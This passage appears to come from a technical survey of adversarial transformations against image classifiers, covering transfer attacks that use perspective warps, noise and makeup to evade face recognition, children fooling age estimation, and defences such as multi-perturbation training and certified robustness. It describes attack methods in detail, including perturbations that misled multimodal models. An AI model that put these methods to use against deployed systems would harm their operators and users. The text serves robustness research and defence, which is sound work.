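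Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier scores a row of eight pixels with weights that alternate between 2 and −1. The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by up to 0.1. If the row's position is fixed, the best attack darkens every pixel with weight 2 and brightens every pixel with weight −1, which lowers the score by 1.2. But if the row then shifts cyclically by one place, each change lines up with the other weight, and the same attack raises the score by 1.2. To lower the average score over both positions, the attacker uses each pixel's average weight, which is 0.5, and so darkens all eight. This lowers the score by only 0.4, but in both positions.

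For a solid object, x is the texture (the colours on its surface) and g is a computer rendering of the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues, who had full access to an ImageNet classifier, used this method to design two 3D-printed objects, then photographed each one 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10.

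Qin and colleagues optimised their attack on speech recognition over simulated rooms so that it would work in different acoustic conditions, but most listeners could then hear the noise. Attackers who need their changes to survive many conditions generally have to make them stronger, so this approach suits those who don't mind being noticed.

### Transformations that help an attack carry over

Random transformations also help attackers who can't see inside the target model. When they compute a perturbation on a substitute model (a surrogate), the perturbation may exploit quirks that other networks don't share. Randomly warping the image during the search makes these quirks harder to exploit.

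Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use the distortion that a flat picture undergoes when someone views it from the side. It moves a point (u, v) to

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1).

The positions of the four corners determine all eight parameters of these formulas. Setting h₃₁ and h₃₂ to zero removes the perspective effect and leaves shifts, rotations, stretching and slanting. At each of ten steps, the attack makes 20 warped copies of the current image, averages their gradients and uses the result to adjust the pixels of the unwarped image. The finished image differs from the original only by additive noise, with an L∞ limit of 16/255.

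The warped attack used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and never queried the targets. It took 0.74 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Over the seven unseen networks, it succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42.3 per cent for the same method without warps. Including ResNet-50, which both attacks fooled every time, the averages are 82.9 and 49.5 per cent. The warped attack computed 20 gradients at each step, compared with one for the plain attack.

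Attacks succeeded more often when the warps were more flexible, up to a point. Random shifts alone had an average success rate of 73.6 per cent, full perspective warps 80.7 per cent, and a mix of simple and complex warps 82.9 per cent, the best result. The best setting let each corner move by up to 30 per cent of the image's width or height, and larger movements reduced success. Elastic warps, which bend the image like rubber, also did worse. Against ConViT, the hardest of the eight networks to fool, they succeeded 23.0 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for perspective warps.

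The calculation looks almost the same as expectation over transformation, but the warps have a different purpose. The turtle's designers simulated viewpoints from which a camera would later see it. Liang, Cao and Xiao's warps stand in for differences between networks, and nobody is expected to warp the resulting images. The warps therefore don't have to be realistic, and the similarity constraint applies only to the noise. In a given paper, "random rotations" may refer to a change the attacker makes to the submitted image, a condition the attack must survive or a technique used only during the search.

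The perturbations also fooled previous-generation multimodal models. Qwen2-VL failed to name the main object in 73 per cent of 100 photographs, Claude 3.5 in 76 per cent and GPT-4o in 58 per cent. ImageNet labels can be very specific, so the models might have missed some of these objects even without an attack.

### Access, queries, visibility and physical use

The table compares the main transformations for images. The last column is partly a judgement, since researchers have tested many of these attacks only on image files.

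| Transformation | Access to the target | Queries to the target | Visibility | Use on real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise | Full, or a surrogate | None | Low | Difficult, since a camera may not record it |
| Smooth warp | Full | None | Low on large photographs | Difficult, since the object must change shape |
| Rotation and shift | Final label | About ten | Obvious but ordinary | Easy |
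| Uniform hue shift | Final label | Up to 1,000 | Often obvious | Possible with coloured light or paint |
| Edit by a generative model | Full, or a surrogate | Often none | Often noticeable | Possible if the attacker can make the object |
| Texture optimised over viewpoints | Full, or a surrogate | None | Often noticeable | Designed for it |
| Makeup or glasses | A surrogate, or none | None | Obvious but ordinary | Easy |

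An attack marked "None" can still need a lot of computation. An attacker with the weights, or with a surrogate, can run the model thousands of times on their own machine without the target's operator noticing. Queries matter when every attempt goes through someone else's service, which may charge for them, limit them or close the attacker's account.

An attacker's choice of transformation often depends more on their access to the model than on how visible the change is. An attacker who sees only final labels can still try ten random rotations and shifts, which were enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on most images. To use faint noise, the same attacker would probably need a suitable surrogate model, and some of the images would still fail to fool the real target.

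### Privacy tools: pixel noise or makeup

People who want to keep face-recognition services from identifying their photographs face this choice today. They are attackers in the technical sense, because they alter an image to make a model fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey the tools available to them and describe the task as finding a transformation T such that

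D(x, T(x)) ≤ ε and F(g(T(x))) ≠ y.

Here F is the recognition service, y is the person's identity and g is anything that happens to the photograph after its release. In the turtle's case, g was lighting and angle, which varied by chance, but the service's operator may choose g to remove the protection. The owner also has to act first, and can't revise a photograph that others have already copied.

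Photograph owners usually can't inspect or query the face recognition service that will process their pictures. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey therefore use several surrogate networks to compute faint pixel noise that moves the networks' representation of the face towards that of another person. The photograph still looks like its owner, so it is still worth sharing. But websites routinely recompress images, which can erase the noise, and software that restores blurred faces can erase it too. Later tools use coarser patterns, which survive compression better.

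Other tools add digital makeup or alter the face with a diffusion model, and some let users describe the look they want in words. Software that removes noise leaves makeup in place because it is part of what the picture shows. Makeup also looks like a choice of style rather than an attempt to hide. However, the user has to accept a changed appearance, and the service can switch to another recognition network or learn to detect the makeup pattern. Printed glasses, which fooled a recogniser in a 2016 experiment, change only a small area and also work in front of a camera.

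Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that no design is best against every countermeasure. Someone sharing a portrait with friends will probably prefer noise, while someone who expects the service to clean images has more reason to choose makeup. Neither should rely on the reported success rates, because most tests used opponents who adapted little or not at all, and there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

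### What attackers have actually done

Public evidence of real attacks points mostly to crude changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who collaborated with industry and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that watch networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and its operators don't invite queries. The most practical attacks are simple changes that an intruder makes with no knowledge of the model.

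*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Such collections need careful reading because in some cases academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that a real attacker must defeat the whole system around a model and need not be subtle.

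This evidence is biased, since victims are more likely to notice a crude attack than a subtle one. It shows that attackers often manage without gradients, but not that none of them use gradients. An attacker could also imitate a gradient attack by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

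Children in Britain are a recent example. Websites there use facial age estimation, in which a model estimates a user's age from a camera image. NEWSru.co.il's *Дети рисуют себе усы на лицах, чтобы обмануть онлайн-системы проверки возраста*, a Russian-language report from May 2026, describes a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents by Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the system estimated his age as 15. Other children submitted videos of other people's faces or showed video-game characters to the camera. About a third of the children had got past an age check, but this figure includes those who only typed in a false birthday.

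In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, these children have an unconstrained action space. No person is watching, so a game character's face works as well as a real one if the model accepts it. The children also don't need a surrogate model or a gradient. They only need to guess what makes a face look older.

An attacker can often succeed by guessing which transformation will work. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* describes a 2026 study in which three researchers digitally added stubble, moustaches, eye makeup or lipstick to photographs and tested seven age-estimation models. Stubble was the most effective, making the models accept an average of 20.8 per cent of the under-age faces they had previously rejected. The researchers tested only the visual models, so a service that also checks other evidence of age might still catch some of these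 children.

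## Defending a model when the attacker chooses the transformation

A defender can train a model on several kinds of transformation at once, or try to prove that every transformation within a stated range is harmless. Both methods require the defender to choose the transformations before any attack, and the attacker can then use a different one.

### Training on one kind of change, several kinds, or combinations

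For a single transformation, adversarial training looks for the network weights w that minimise

average over (x, y) of max over θ in S of L(F_w(T(x; θ)), y).

S is the set of parameters the defender expects, such as all angles up to 30 degrees. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the defender solves approximately by attacking every training image. The formula does not reward resistance to changes outside S.

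Now suppose the defender expects n kinds of change, and let ℓᵢ be the highest loss that kind i can cause on a training image. The defender can minimise either the worst case or the average:

max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) or (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n.

If noise can raise the loss on an image to 0.4 and rotation can raise it to 1.4, worst-case training uses only the rotated copy. This matches an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. Average training uses both copies, with a mean loss of 0.9. With n kinds of change, both methods need n attacks on every training image, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

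An attacker may also apply several changes to the same image. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, write a warp followed by noise as

T(x; ω) + δ.

On CIFAR-10, the flow field ω, which warps the image, may move each pixel by up to 0.3 pixels, and the noise δ may change each value by up to 8 brightness steps. In each round, the attack adjusts the warp, recomputes the gradient on the warped image, and then adjusts the noise. Training on the resulting images prepares the network for warping and noise together.

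### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in one simple classification task, no classifier can resist both changes within a certain L∞ limit and changes within a certain L1 limit. The L1 limit restricts the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has mean 200 when y is +1 and −200 when y is −1. The sum's standard deviation is 100, so its sign matches y about 98 per cent of the time.

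An L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.04, is far too small to reverse the strong feature, but it lets the attacker lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their average sum for positive examples from 200 to −200. An L1 budget of 2 can change that sum by only 2, but it is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the L∞ attack, and one that relies on the sum resists only the L1 attack.

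This limit applies to every classifier. An attacker can use the L∞ budget to make a positive example's weak features lean negative, or the L1 budget to reverse a negative example's strong feature. Both altered inputs then follow the same distribution, with a strong feature that is usually positive and weak features that lean negative. Any label the classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two originals, so its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50 per cent, no better than always giving the same answer.

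Defending against rotation and shifting conflicts with defending against L∞ noise for a similar reason. Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around y. The weak features are interchangeable, so a shift helps the attacker only by moving the strong feature. Shifts of up to three pixels along each axis can move it to any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all 49 and use the remaining weak features, but then L∞ noise defeats it. If it relies on the strong feature instead, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average error is at least 50 per cent minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows, so the conflict is nearly complete.

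Real images are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh do not treat the proofs as evidence that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. They trained networks to measure how large the conflict is.

### The measured cost of training on two kinds

The attacker could choose either of two kinds of change for each image. The ceiling in the table is the accuracy that one network would reach if it matched a separate specialist on each kind and the two defenses did not conflict. "Rotation" includes shifts, with the limits Engstrom and colleagues used. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

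| Accuracy when the attacker picks the worse kind | MNIST, L∞ or rotation | CIFAR-10, L∞ or rotation | CIFAR-10, L∞ or L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L∞ only | 0.2% | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Trained on the other kind only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.1% |
| Trained on both (worst case) | 83.8% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Ceiling | 91.4% | 71.0% | 66.2% |

Training on both kinds is clearly worthwhile, and the shortfall of five to eight points is much smaller than one might expect from the theorems. The networks trained on both kinds classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly even under attack, so they may have failed to learn features that resist both and memorised images instead.

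Training on three norms at once went much worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L∞, L1 and L2 changes, and it appeared to resist all three when they attacked it using gradients. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks small L∞ changes to the black background. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient attack gets no indication that larger changes would help.

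Resisting each kind of change separately also does not guarantee resistance to a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits a single budget between two kinds, for example using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Mixing L∞ noise with rotation lowered it from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST.

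Mixing two kinds of noise doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. If one kind can lower the classifier's score by 0.9 and the other by 0.6, half of each lowers it by 0.75, which is less than the first kind achieves alone. Mixing a rotation with noise may help, because the damage from a rotation isn't proportional to its angle. Half the angle may do nearly all the harm, and the attacker can still use half the noise budget to do more.

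The attacker in Zhang and Wang's experiments does not have to divide anything and can use the full warp and the full noise together.

| CIFAR-10 training | Unaltered | Noise | Warp | Warp and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warp | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Warp and noise | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |

Training on the combination more than doubled accuracy under the combined attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nine points compared with noise training. A version that needs less computation, because it attacks each training image with a single step, seemed to do far better, with 92.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 53.1 per cent under the combined attack. That result is doubtful because the combined attack ran for only 20 steps, and the same network's accuracy under noise alone fell from 64.0 to 52.7 per cent when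 the test attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20. The order of the changes also matters a little, since adding the noise before the warp lowered this network's accuracy from 53.1 to 48.5 per cent.

### What carries over to other changes

In the table above, training on noise and warps together protected against noise better than training on noise alone, so the two don't seem to conflict. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern on three image datasets. As they strengthened training against pixel changes, networks steadily improved at resisting smooth warps but tended to get worse at resisting rotation and shifting. They suggest that training against pixel changes makes a network rely on overall shape, while the warps mostly disturb fine local detail. Rotation, by contrast, moves the whole shape. A defender therefore cannot treat warps, rotation and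 shifting as a single category of "spatial" changes.

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, tested 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blurring, changes of brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. For each image and each transformation, their attack tried 50 random settings and kept the most damaging one. An ordinary ImageNet network classified 68.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 21.4 per cent under attack, averaged over the 24 transformations.

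Their defence picks one of the 24 at random each time it trains on an image and applies it with random settings. This raised average accuracy under attack to 50.0 per cent and accuracy on unaltered images to 71.8 per cent, while adding almost no computation to training. In a test with ten classes, random settings protected a network about as well as worst-of-10 training did. This may not hold with a thousand classes, since worst-of-10 training was far better than random training in the earlier ImageNet results for rotation.

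In Sehwag and colleagues' results, a single network trained on all the transformations gained somewhat less accuracy on some of them than networks trained separately for each, although they conclude that the training objectives do not conflict. Training a separate network for each geometric transformation improved accuracy under that transformation by 27.8 points on average, compared with 21.0 for the single network. For weather, the gains were 37.7 and 32.9 points. There was no such loss for noise or blurring. The 50 per cent figure is an average over attackers who each use one known transformation. An attacker who could choose among all 24 for each image would succeed more often.

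Training on one transformation raised accuracy against others in the same group by 6 to 20 points on ImageNet. Accuracy against transformations in other groups fell by a quarter of a point on average. Training on blurs, for instance, lowered accuracy under changes of brightness and contrast by 6 points. A ten-class network trained on all the physical transformations had 0 per cent accuracy under L∞ noise of just 2/255. Adding L∞ noise to the training mix raised this to 64 per cent but lowered accuracy on the physical transformations by 1 to 5 points.

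*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for measuring whether a defence carries over to attacks it wasn't trained on. It has six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on: L1 noise, elastic warps, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises even the fog and snow, for example by adjusting the direction and intensity of the snowflakes. The optimised flakes were fainter than those in random snowfall but fooled the network more often.

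Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with networks trained on the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

100 × [sum of the model's accuracies under A] / [sum of the best accuracies reached by training on A].

A model scores 50 if its accuracy is 30 per cent where the specialists reach 60 per cent. The last column below averages the scores for the six attacks. All the networks classify ImageNet-100 images.

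| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, L∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget tried | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on L∞ noise carries over to other attacks to some extent, since even the worst of these networks scored more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But increasing the L∞ budget beyond a moderate size improved the L∞ score and lowered the score on everything else. A researcher who measured only L∞ robustness would have picked the network trained at 16/255 over the one trained at 4/255. L2 training did better, and Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on by training against more attacks. Perceptual adversarial training is another, later attempt to cover changes that the defender has not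 listed. A benchmark can include only attacks that its designers have thought of, so a high score is encouraging but does not guarantee robustness to new attacks.

### Sorting inputs by the kind of attack

In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh describe a strategy that their CIFAR-10 networks failed to learn. Because the rotated images had black corners, a program could send any image with black corners to a network trained on rotation and every other image to one trained on noise. It would then match both networks on average.

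Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, build a defence on a more general form of this idea. They first ask why training against norm-bounded noise would interfere with training against colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small L2 perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of g. A small colour change can raise it only through the part of g along the directions in which colour changes move the image. The network therefore needs a short gradient to resist noise and a gradient perpendicular to the colour directions to resist recolouring.

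The network can't make g zero, because it has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues express this as a condition that g must have at least a certain product with a task direction u:

g · u ≥ C.

For L2, the shortest gradient g that meets the condition has length C/‖u‖₂. If g must also be perpendicular to the set V of colour directions, the shortest length is C/dist(u, V), where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the nearest point of V.

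Suppose there are only two directions, the first of which is a colour change, and that u = (0.6, 0.8) and C = 1. The shortest gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, but its first entry makes the network sensitive to colour. If that entry is set to zero, the gradient must be (0, 1.25), which has length 1.25, so the network becomes 25 per cent more sensitive to noise.

The argument applies to very small changes and assumes that u lies partly along the colour directions, as it would if colour helped to identify the object. It does not cover L∞, the norm used in half of the paper's norm-bounded tests. The conflict is also not universal, since Laidlaw and Feizi found that training on additive noise protected networks from slight recolouring about as well as training on recolouring did.

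The defence separates the two jobs by spatial frequency. Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail, which changes quickly from one pixel to the next, while a colour filter mostly alters broad areas. During training, the program sorts the known attacks into six groups by these patterns, and a small classifier learns to recognise the groups. The classifier then predicts the group of each new image, and the main network processes the image with filters reserved for that group.

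Xie and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-100 against two norm-bounded attacks and five colour attacks, including ReColorAdv and the colour-filter attack ACE. RAMP is an earlier method for combining several norms.

| Defence (ResNet-34) | Unaltered | L∞, 8/255 | ACE | Mean of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
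| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD had the best mean in five of six combinations of dataset and network, by up to 11.3 points. In the sixth, on small ImageNet pictures, it reached 12.2 per cent, compared with 14.1 for an earlier method. When Xie and colleagues replaced most of the colour attacks with warps and edits by a generative model, TaFD led in all six. The result is better balanced but not strong in absolute terms. Against an attacker who always used L∞ noise, the CIFAR-100 network would keep less than a third of the accuracy that the best specialist on RobustBench keeps.

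Most of the improvement seems to come from sorting the images rather than from the frequency analysis. The CIFAR-100 mean fell to 26.0 per cent without sorting, but was 29.4 per cent with sorting and no separation by frequency.

An attacker can try to fool the small classifier so that the image goes through the wrong filters. Xie and colleagues tried this with full knowledge of the defence. The small classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero for L∞ noise and ReColorAdv, but the main network made no more errors than before. The researchers suggest that noise becomes weaker when it is reshaped to resemble another attack, and that pursuing two goals at once hampers the search. If the second explanation is right, a better search might find a stronger attack. They trained on every kind of attack they tested and applied only one kind to each image, so the results don't cover new kinds of attack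 or combinations.

### Proving that no setting works

Certification can show that no setting of a transformation within a stated range fools the model, whereas training and testing can't rule out settings that weren't tried. If an attacker may shift an image only by whole pixels, the defender can try every shift. But rotation angles are continuous, and *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) notes that even a search over a million of them leaves gaps.

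The proofs for norm-bounded noise start from a range of values for each pixel. They can be adapted to hue shifts by finding the range that each pixel covers as the hue changes, but separate ranges ignore the fact that one number controls all the pixels. For example, if an attacker may only brighten or darken the earlier row of eight pixels as a whole, by up to 0.1, a proof based on separate ranges must also cover every pattern of noise up to 0.1. With this method, Mohapatra and colleagues could prove a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network robust to hue shifts of only about 3 degrees on average, out of the 360 degrees of the colour wheel.

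Their own method, Semantify-NN, adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. The enlarged network takes the hue shift or the angle as its input, so the verifier needs a range for only that number. They also split the range into pieces and verify each piece separately, because the bounds are tighter over a short range. The table gives average results for 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong label.

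| Network | Change | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting | Smallest change found to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hue | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Traffic signs | Hue | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| MNIST, convolutional | Rotation | 0.17° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| Traffic signs | Rotation | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Rotation | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |

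Where the last two columns are close, the proof covers nearly every case in which the network is robust. The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 60 to 70 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

Interpolation makes rotation much harder to verify than hue. Near the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, about 16 pixels from the centre, each degree of rotation moves the point that a new pixel is sampled from by roughly 0.28 of a pixel. Only the original pixels nearest that point affect the new pixel, so each contributes over only about 7 degrees of rotation, and its contribution rises from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. Verifiers enclose such curves between two straight lines, which cannot fit closely over a wide range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that simply splitting the range of angles would require about 40,000 pieces, so they share part of the calculation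 between pieces.

There is a second reason to split the range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier of this type approves a set of images in one pass, it also approves every blend of them. A blend of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side is a cross. The verifier could therefore approve all the angles at once only if the network also labeled the cross a 1, although no rotation can produce it.

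DeepG, another method from 2019, fits the lines more closely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues describe its steps for one pixel in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

1. Compute the pixel's value at several sample angles.
2. Find the straight line that lies on or below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
3. Calculate the fastest rate at which the gap between the true value and the line can change.
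4. Use that rate to work out how far the true value could dip below the line between the points checked, and lower the line by that much.
5. Repeat the process for a line above the samples.

Suppose a pixel has values of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The best lower line is 0.50 + 0.05θ, where θ is the angle in degrees, and it touches the first and last samples. Suppose the gap between the pixel's value and this line is 0.02 at 0.5 degrees and 0.01 at 1.5 degrees, and can't change by more than 0.04 per degree. Every angle in the range is within half a degree of one of these two points, so the gap can fall at most 0.02 below its value there and is never less than −0.01. Lowering the line to 0.49 + 0.05θ therefore makes it a proven bound. Checking more points would reduce the correction. A verifier then carries the lines for all the pixels through the network and checks that the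 lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label.

DeepG is precise but slow, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and then refines the correction step by step. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their April 2026 version, Super-DeepG, replaces the repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It runs up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision, so it can split the range much more finely. It also certified networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, even though the networks had not been specially trained to resist geometric changes.

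### Proofs from random copies

Smoothing is an alternative that needs no analysis of the network's layers. Like the defence of Engstrom and colleagues, it takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the input, but it also uses the known distribution of the random parameters to prove that the result is stable.

Suppose the program adds the same random brightness shift to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the label "cat" with probability p. If the attacker brightens the image by s first, the bell curve simply moves by s. As long as no value hits 0 or 1, "cat" remains the most common label for any s smaller than

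σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.128. The program has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated probability, not with certainty. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for aircraft because they require guarantees without that uncertainty.

Interpolation also makes the proof harder. Brightening an image by 0.05 and then by 0.03 is the same as brightening it by 0.08, but rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 5 is not exactly the same as rotating it by 15, because each rotation blends the pixels again. The proof therefore needs an extra bound on the difference. *TSS* (2020) derives one for each transformation. It notes that an earlier smoothing method could certify ImageNet networks only against random rotations, not against an attacker who picks the angle.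 *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes such as pixelation, where two changes in a row don't equal a single change of the same kind. Its certified accuracy was similar to that of *TSS* for shifts and one type of blur, and slightly lower for rotation and scaling, where *TSS* has a tighter bound.

### Changes outside the certificate

Each of these proofs covers only the exact transformation in its statement. The rotation proofs of Mohapatra and colleagues assume a particular interpolation formula and fill the corners by extending the pixels at the border, so they don't cover an attacker who leaves the corners black. The choice of fill can matter a great deal, as Engstrom and colleagues found when they changed it in their attack.

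Separate certificates for two transformations don't guarantee robustness to their combination. A network with one proof for rotations and another for L∞ noise may still fail when an attacker rotates an image slightly and then adds faint noise. Combining two networks doesn't solve this. Tramèr and Boneh warn that if each network resists one kind of change, the pair may resist neither. A defender who wants a guarantee against the combination has to prove it directly, with more parameters to split and looser bounds. A proof also doesn't cover transformations it leaves out, so proving that a runway detector tolerates every rotation in some range doesn't show that it tolerates fog.
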